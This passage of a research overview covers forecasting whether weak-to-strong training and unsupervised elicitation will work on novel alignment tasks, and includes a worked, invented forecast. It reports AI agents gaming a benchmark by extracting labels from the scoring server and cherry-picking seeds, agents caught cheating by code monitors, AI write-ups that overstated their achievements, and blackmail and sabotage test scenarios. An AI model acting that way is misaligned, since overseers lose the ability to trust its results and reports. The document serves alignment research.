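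The methods also had trouble when the competing feature occurred naturally. LIAR is a dataset of political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better. Both prompts clearly stated the wanted concept, so a clear instruction may not be enough to elicit it.

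The second problem is imbalanced training data. A company that monitors AI agents for sabotage will mostly have examples of harmless behaviour. Canavan and colleagues imitated this imbalance with Ctrl-Z, a dataset in which an AI agent runs ten computer commands and sometimes downloads and runs a malicious program. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen safe sequence of commands as safer than a randomly chosen malicious one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

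When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it doesn't use those examples. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that performance on Ctrl-Z was low even with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length.

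On GSM8K, the effect of imbalance depended on its direction. CCS did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well or better when every solution was incorrect. The researchers expected the first result but not the second. A forecaster therefore can't assume that equally imbalanced training sets do equal harm.

The third problem is questions without a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the opinions. They measured this with

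relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / [½ Var(maths) + ½ Var(politics) + ¼ (difference in means)²]

Var is the variance of the scores. If the maths scores have a variance of 4, the political scores have a variance of 1 and the means are equal, relative confidence is 2 / 2.5 = 80%. If both sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50%. With Llama 3.1 70B, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. One prompting method labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct.

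The researchers tried two remedies. They combined many probes, in case some had found the right concept, and they trained probes on labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones together. Combining probes from principal component analysis avoided the confusion with political leaning on LIAR, but not with toxicity on the news comments. No method did well on all three problems.

These results apply most directly to prompts and linear probes, since Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. A newer model that can reason before answering might also follow the prompt better. But the tests gave unsupervised probes an advantage in one respect. These probes produce scores without indicating which end of the scale means "true", and the researchers used correct labels to choose the better direction. Someone using such a probe on an unfamiliar task would have no correct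 labels to check against, and might choose the wrong direction without noticing.

### Tuning methods to the test

A method can also score well because researchers or AI agents have adapted it to a particular dataset. In the clearest example, an automated study by Wen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for the methods people had tuned. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents' result wasn't limited to examples much like the training data, because the test also included preference data from other sources.

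The researchers then applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and code, allowing changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied on the predictions the strong model made before training, which were much weaker on code.

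The agents also found ways to score well without eliciting anything:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and chose that answer.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped solutions by which model had probably written them, then worked out which groups were usually correct.
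- Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one with the best test score.
- Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these shortcuts. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used them, so the shortcuts don't invalidate the 0.97. But the agents could submit unlimited predictions, so they were using the test set to choose among methods. This inflates the best score even without deliberate cheating. If random error in PGR has a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 100 equally good methods will appear about 0.10 better than it is.

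Testing on harder or different examples of the same kind didn't reliably reveal when methods relied on shortcuts. On mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the training dataset also did well on the out-of-distribution tests, because those tests contained the same patterns. A forecaster running a pilot should therefore hold out at least one entirely separate dataset and use it only once, after choosing the method.

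The attempt to use an agent-designed method on Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to interpret. The method compares the strong model's preference between two replies with the weak supervisor's label, estimates how reliable the label is, and trains the student on a combination of the preference and the label. It depends on the strong model having a clear preference before training. On Anthropic's production data, Sonnet 4's base model showed only slight preferences when it had to answer "A" or "B" immediately, so these did little to correct the weak labels. The resulting gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

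Wen and colleagues suspect an elicitation failure, because they neither let the model reason before choosing nor compared the probabilities of longer answers. That is plausible but untested. The preferences might instead be absent, or too weak to be useful for this purpose. The test used one method and one simple way of measuring preferences, so it is poor evidence that automated research can't improve training at production scale. But the PGR of 0.78 on small models didn't transfer in the one case the researchers tried.

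A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), extends this kind of research to ten alignment failures, including some that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Forecasters face the same gap, because agents can only optimise a score that someone knows how to calculate.

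### Reasons the results may be too pessimistic

Current methods may elicit less than future ones will. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the chatbot preference data. This shows that ordinary training loses some of what the weak labels can elicit, although stopping this way isn't a usable method because finding the best moment required correct labels.

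Combining improvements can help more. On the preference data, where ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, then stopped weak-to-strong training at the best moment. The results became competitive with those on language tasks and chess. On chess, they also had the weak model train a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one still, and so on. Accuracy had levelled off when a small model supervised a very large one directly, but it kept rising with these intermediate steps. This helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on the preference data.

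To handle weak labels with systematic mistakes, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a training loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Burns and colleagues had tried that loss without selecting examples and found no improvement, so any benefit may depend on the selection.

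Results also depend on the size of the gap between supervisor and student. The original experiments included pairs whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. Burns and colleagues suggest that in practice people might only need to bridge a gap equivalent to a factor of about ten thousand. If so, the pairs with the largest gaps make the task look harder than it will be. But this comparison is speculative, because nobody knows how to express the difference between a human reviewer and a future model as a ratio of compute.

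Human supervisors also have options that the weak models in these experiments lacked. They can consult one another, run tests, decline to label cases they don't understand, and use AI systems to find problems they would have missed. Better labels should generally make elicitation easier. Burns and colleagues regard such methods as complementary to weak-to-strong training, but they tested only students that learned from a fixed set of labels.

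Students may also resist copying their supervisors' mistakes for reasons deeper than the details of current training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses students that train to convergence without regularisation and choose from the same set of rules as their supervisors. They therefore lack the advantages that earlier proofs relied on, such as extra capacity or early stopping. If students can outperform their supervisors even then, the gains are less likely to depend on one fortunate training choice. But the analysis covers linear regression, so it can't show whether a language model will copy human mistakes.

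### Which concerns have evidence behind them

Researchers have shown that successful elicitation depends on conditions that benchmarks often meet and real tasks may not. Gains shrink when a student model can easily copy its supervisor, and they can disappear when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar data. Unsupervised methods often find the most salient concept instead of the intended one. It is still conjecture that leakage has substantially raised published figures for performance gap recovered (PGR), and that future models will readily copy human mistakes.

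Researchers could test the effect of leakage by pretraining two language models that differ only in whether their pretraining data includes the task. An invented task would be best, because filters miss many paraphrases of a real task in the data. For example, researchers could invent a rule for deciding whether a program is safe based on a combination of several properties of its code. Both models would be pretrained on many programs with each property, but only one would be pretrained on documents that apply the rule. Researchers would then run the same weak-to-strong experiment on both models, with equally accurate labels.

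If PGR were 0.6 for the model that had seen the rule applied and 0.5 for the other, leakage would be a minor concern for that kind of task, but if the second figure were 0.1, most of the gain would depend on leakage. Researchers would also need to check the ceilings, because a model that had never seen the rule might do worse even with correct labels, and PGR alone would not show that. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether the effect shrinks as models grow, which matters because researchers could probably pretrain only small models for the test, while the forecast would concern a much larger one.

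## Making the forecast for a novel alignment task

Even after running all the measurements described so far, a forecaster still has to combine the results into one prediction about a task nobody has tried. How much the measurements help depends on the task.

### Three alignment tasks compared

The table compares three tasks for which a developer might train a strong model on imperfect labels. Most developers keep their pretraining data private, so the first row is a judgement about what web text plausibly contains.

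| | Choosing the better chat reply | Detecting harmful behaviour in long, unfamiliar code | Judging whether a new alignment proposal would work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining data | Vast numbers of conversations and rated answers | Plenty of code and some malware analysis, but few long programs with the hidden flaw pointed out | Many papers and arguments, but few proposals with a tested verdict |
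| Who can label it | Almost anyone | Security experts, slowly | Researchers, who often disagree |
| Can anyone check the outcome? | Mostly, by asking more people | Often, by running the code or planting the flaw | For proposals about today's models, but not in advance for future ones |
| Competing feature | Length, polish or flattery | Whether the code would look suspicious to a reviewer | Whether experts would find the proposal convincing |

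Chat replies are the most familiar of the three, but skill at judging them may not carry over to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted examples of an AI agent behaving well when it had an opportunity to do something unethical. They tried selecting examples with a reward model used to train chatbots, but this worked worse than asking a language model to keep the examples in which the agent didn't take the opportunity. They believe the reward model was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in that setting.

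There is some evidence that models can monitor code. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that wrote programs to train other models. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 read each program and blocked it if it broke rules, such as the ban on using test data. After each run, a second check covered the agents' full records, which were too long for a model to read at once. This second check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. That figure leaves out any cheating that went undetected, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, whereas someone hiding a backdoor would be.

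Alignment proposals are the hardest of the three to label. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training directly on human feedback isn't enough for this work, because people may approve of something that is wrong. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar problem with AI reviewers. Some AI-written write-ups convinced them that the writer had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact type of cheating. Labels based on how convincing a proposal is would be open to the same error, though the post's evidence is its author's experience rather than a controlled test.

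### Does a capable model know whether its work is sound?

The optimistic case builds on the premise behind weak-to-strong training, which is that a model able to do complex work must represent whether the work is sound, because otherwise it would keep making mistakes.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, accept much of this and explain why it may not be enough. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor also forecasts the video correctly for those plans, it must in some sense represent the fact that the video would be misleading.

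Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal computation. People can provide reliable labels only for plans simple enough for them to follow. Two very different reporters would fit those labels:

- The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether that is inside the vault.
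- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

The two agree on every plan that people understand but differ when a plan is sophisticated enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters. When the labels contain mistakes, the simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes. If people make no mistakes, the two fit equally well, so the labels can't distinguish them.

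Preferring the simpler reporter might not help. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. It also describes detecting the simulator by comparing the reporter with a model known to predict human behaviour. Similarly, a forecaster can check whether the strong model's features fit the reviewers' verdicts better than they fit the truth.

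A forecaster can't infer how likely the failure is from this objection, because Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case and so reject any method with a single plausible counterexample. They also think it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening. OpenAI's finding that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes is mildly encouraging.

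The optimistic case is weaker for alignment proposals than for the vault. The vault predictor has to match real camera footage, so it needs to represent what happens in the vault. A model that learned about alignment from text has to match what people wrote, so it may only need to represent which proposals people find convincing. The case would be stronger if developers had also trained the model on the results of real tests.

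### Failures with benchmarks and work without them

Some alignment research is easy to score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, because public benchmarks already measure them. They contrast these with hard-to-supervise problems such as eliciting latent knowledge. With a benchmark, researchers use an objective score to judge whether a fix works, so flawed human judgement can't lead them to accept one that doesn't.

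Their agents, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods and tested each by training a small model for about 30 minutes. The success metric resembles PGR, with the untrained model's score as the starting point and a perfect score as the ceiling.

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for giving in to users) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% for alignment in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

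Much of this looks like elicitation. The rules banned copying answers from a stronger model, and 74% of the methods trained the model on its own outputs. However, Chen and colleagues used a model for a given failure only if it scored above 5% on every benchmark before training, because a model scoring near zero might lack the ability. The results therefore show what training can do when the right behaviour already occurs some of the time. For an unfamiliar task, the forecaster also has to find out whether it occurs at all.

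The study also appeared under a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It doesn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. New or rare failures may have no benchmark for the agents to optimise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that a safety argument can reach a wrong conclusion even if each piece of research in it is correct. For example, a developer might wrongly conclude that a model is honest because five sound experiments each ruled out one kind of deception.

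Benchmarked work can still provide good stand-in tasks. The agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its result. A forecaster could pair such papers with the later scores to test whether a model can predict which methods will work.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer wants a strong model to judge alignment proposals. Experienced reviewers will label 2,000 proposals as likely to work or not, and the developer will fine-tune the model on those labels. The numbers in this example are invented.

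For this forecast, a proposal works if a team that implements it finds within a year that it reduces the intended failure, in tests its authors didn't choose and without serious side effects. The forecaster predicts the student's accuracy at judging new proposals, half of which work. The forecast excludes proposals that nobody can test until more capable models exist, because they can't be judged in time.

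The forecaster also has 200 older proposals with known outcomes, half of which worked. The reviewers judged 62% of them correctly.

| Step | Invented result | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Open training data contains many alignment papers but only about 50 proposals with a tested verdict | The wording is familiar, but the rule may not be |
| Sampling | The base model finds the real flaw in 12 of 30 failed proposals | The model has some of the ability |
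| Linear probe | 66% on the older proposals, and 84% on a familiar task with as many labels | The model represents little that the reviewers lack, at least in an accessible form |
| Transferability score (LogME) | −1.36 with the true outcomes and −1.27 with the reviewers' labels | The features fit the reviewers' verdicts better than the truth |
| Pilot | PGR falls from 0.63 to 0.07 as the tasks become less familiar | Results on familiar tasks won't carry over |
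| Stress test | PGR halves when the supervisor's mistakes are easy to copy | The pilot result needs a discount |

In the sampling test, the model must name a proposal's flaw because a yes/no verdict is too easy to guess. The forecaster samples 20 critiques of each of 30 proposals whose failure became known only after the model's training data ended, and experts check whether any critique names the real flaw. At least one does for 12 of the proposals. A vague critique could fit almost any proposal, so the experts also check each flaw against critiques written for other proposals. Those match in 3 of the 30 cases, so about 9 of the 12 successes are probably genuine.

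The critiques may not reveal how a model reached its verdict. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The experts should therefore judge whether a critique is correct without assuming that it explains the verdict.

The probe leads the reviewers by only 4 points, and with 200 proposals its accuracy is uncertain by about 6.6 points either way. A LogME of about −1.42 would mean the features carry no information about the labels. Both scores are better than that, but the reviewers' labels fit better, so a student could easily learn to imitate the reviewers.

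The pilot uses four stand-in tasks, in order of increasing distance from pretraining:

| Stand-in task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will an ordinary training technique improve a benchmark score? | 66% | 76% | 82% | 0.63 |
| Will a fix for a known alignment failure improve its benchmark? | 64% | 71% | 80% | 0.44 |
| Will the same fix hold up in a later open-ended audit? | 60% | 64% | 76% | 0.25 |
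| Will a fix work on a simulated learner with invented training rules? | 56% | 57% | 70% | 0.07 |

The forecaster judges that the real task lies between the audit and the simulated learner. The midpoint between them has a PGR of 0.16 and a ceiling of 73%.

For the stress test, the forecaster repeats the audit task with simple mistakes in the labels, marking confidently written proposals as successes whenever the supervisor would have been wrong about the same number of cases. The student's accuracy falls from 64% to 62%, which halves the PGR. Applying the same discount to the real task gives a PGR of 0.08:

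student's accuracy = 62% + 0.08 × (73% − 62%) ≈ 63%

The forecast includes no further deduction for the probe and LogME results, because nobody has calibrated a formula for combining them with a pilot, and the fall in PGR may already reflect the weakness they detected. The halving may also partly count the same problem twice. Without it, the expected gain over the reviewers would be about 2 points instead of 1.

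The range comes from asking how wrong the main assumptions could be. If the real task turned out to be like predicting improvement on a benchmark, the PGR would be 0.44 and the ceiling 80%, for a gain of about 8 points. If the student copied most of the reviewers' mistakes and added some of its own, it might lose about 3 points. The forecaster could report this as follows:

After training, the model will probably judge about 63% of new proposals correctly, 1 percentage point more than the reviewers. There is an 80% chance that the difference will be between −3 and +8 points. The estimate is low because the gains shrank on less familiar tasks and the model's features fit the reviewers' verdicts better than the true outcomes. The base model did find the real flaw in some failed proposals, which kept the estimate from being lower. The forecast doesn't cover proposals that can only be tested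 on future models.

The 80% is a judgement, since too few comparable forecasts exist to calculate it from.

A forecast should also specify what result would overturn it. On a yes/no question, exactly one of the student and the reviewers is right whenever they disagree, so the disagreements determine the gain:

gain = share of disagreements × (2 × student's success rate on them − 1)

If they disagree on 20% of proposals, a gain of 1 point means that the student is right in 52.5% of the disagreements. The developer could choose 40 disagreements at random and implement those proposals. If the student were right about 28 or more, the implied gain would be at least 8 points. A result that high would have only about a 2% chance of occurring if the true gain were 1 point, so the forecaster should raise the estimate substantially.

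This check requires the developer to implement some proposals that the reviewers rejected. Teams normally test only the ideas they like, so they would find out when the student wrongly rejected a proposal, but never when it rightly approved one that the reviewers had rejected.

### If every stand-in is familiar

Suppose the forecaster had used only the two most familiar stand-ins. Their average PGR is 0.53 and their average ceiling is 81%, so the estimate for the real task would be

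62% + 0.53 × (81% − 62%) ≈ 72%

That is a gain of 10 points instead of 1. Used separately, the two stand-ins give estimates of about 70% and 75%, so the forecast would also look precise. Adding more familiar tasks would narrow the range further without bringing it closer to the true value.

If the developer then used the model to screen 1,000 proposals, half of them unsound, it would expect the model to approve about 140 of the unsound ones. At 63% accuracy, the model would approve about 185, assuming it misjudged sound and unsound proposals equally often. The developer might also have removed human checks because of the higher accuracy estimate.

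The familiar stand-ins also don't show why the failure happens. On the simulated learner, correct labels raise accuracy to 70%, but weak labels raise it only to 57%. This suggests that better labels would help, which the forecaster couldn't have learned from tasks where weak labels already worked well.

### Can training on relevant text reduce the distance?

Developers can try to make a task more familiar by first training the model on relevant text. OpenAI's researchers improved PGR on chat preferences by training on unlabelled conversations. The evidence on alignment is mixed.

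The most encouraging results come from Kutasov and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent in fictional situations that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows its average rate of misbehavior after training on different data.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
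| Similar situations in which the agent behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also reasons about its values | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data was the least like the test, since the model only talked to a user and took no actions. Training on it still matched the best result from data more like the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and did better in a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when Claude did not rewrite the answers to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

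Training on ordinary documents also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, its rate of blackmail in their test fell from 65% to 19%. In their experiments, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results show that training can carry over to situations that look very different. But pretraining data is full of text in which blackmail is wrong, so the model had most likely learned this already and only needed to act on it. Judging alignment proposals requires knowledge the model may not have.

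OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is less encouraging. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained copies of it on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved either well or badly. They then trained the copies to reason, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour did best and the copy trained on bad behaviour did worst, as expected. The difference was smaller on questions drawn from a textbook. In more realistic chats, these two copies did not differ consistently, and on agentic tasks, neither kind of document changed the average score significantly.

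The two studies used different documents, tests and models, so their results could disagree for several reasons. One possibility is that documents mainly change what a model learns from later alignment training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. OpenAI's experiment had no alignment training after the documents. If this explanation is right, relevant text could also affect whether a student trained on weak labels learns to give correct answers or its supervisor's answers, but nobody has tested that.

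In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, because Lindsey was describing what usually happens and they were reporting techniques that had turned out to be surprisingly effective. A forecaster should therefore expect little transfer from alignment training unless a test on distant tasks shows otherwise.

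Training on more alignment text could even make the model worse at judging proposals. Most of this text records what people believed about a proposal, so the model might mainly get better at predicting what experts find convincing. Descriptions of proposals paired with test results, including failures and the reasons for them, would be more useful. The forecaster should keep the evaluation proposals out of the training text, then repeat the LogME comparison and the tests on the two least familiar stand-ins. If the score for the reviewers' labels rises more than the score for the true outcomes, the extra training has probably made the reviewers easier to imitate.
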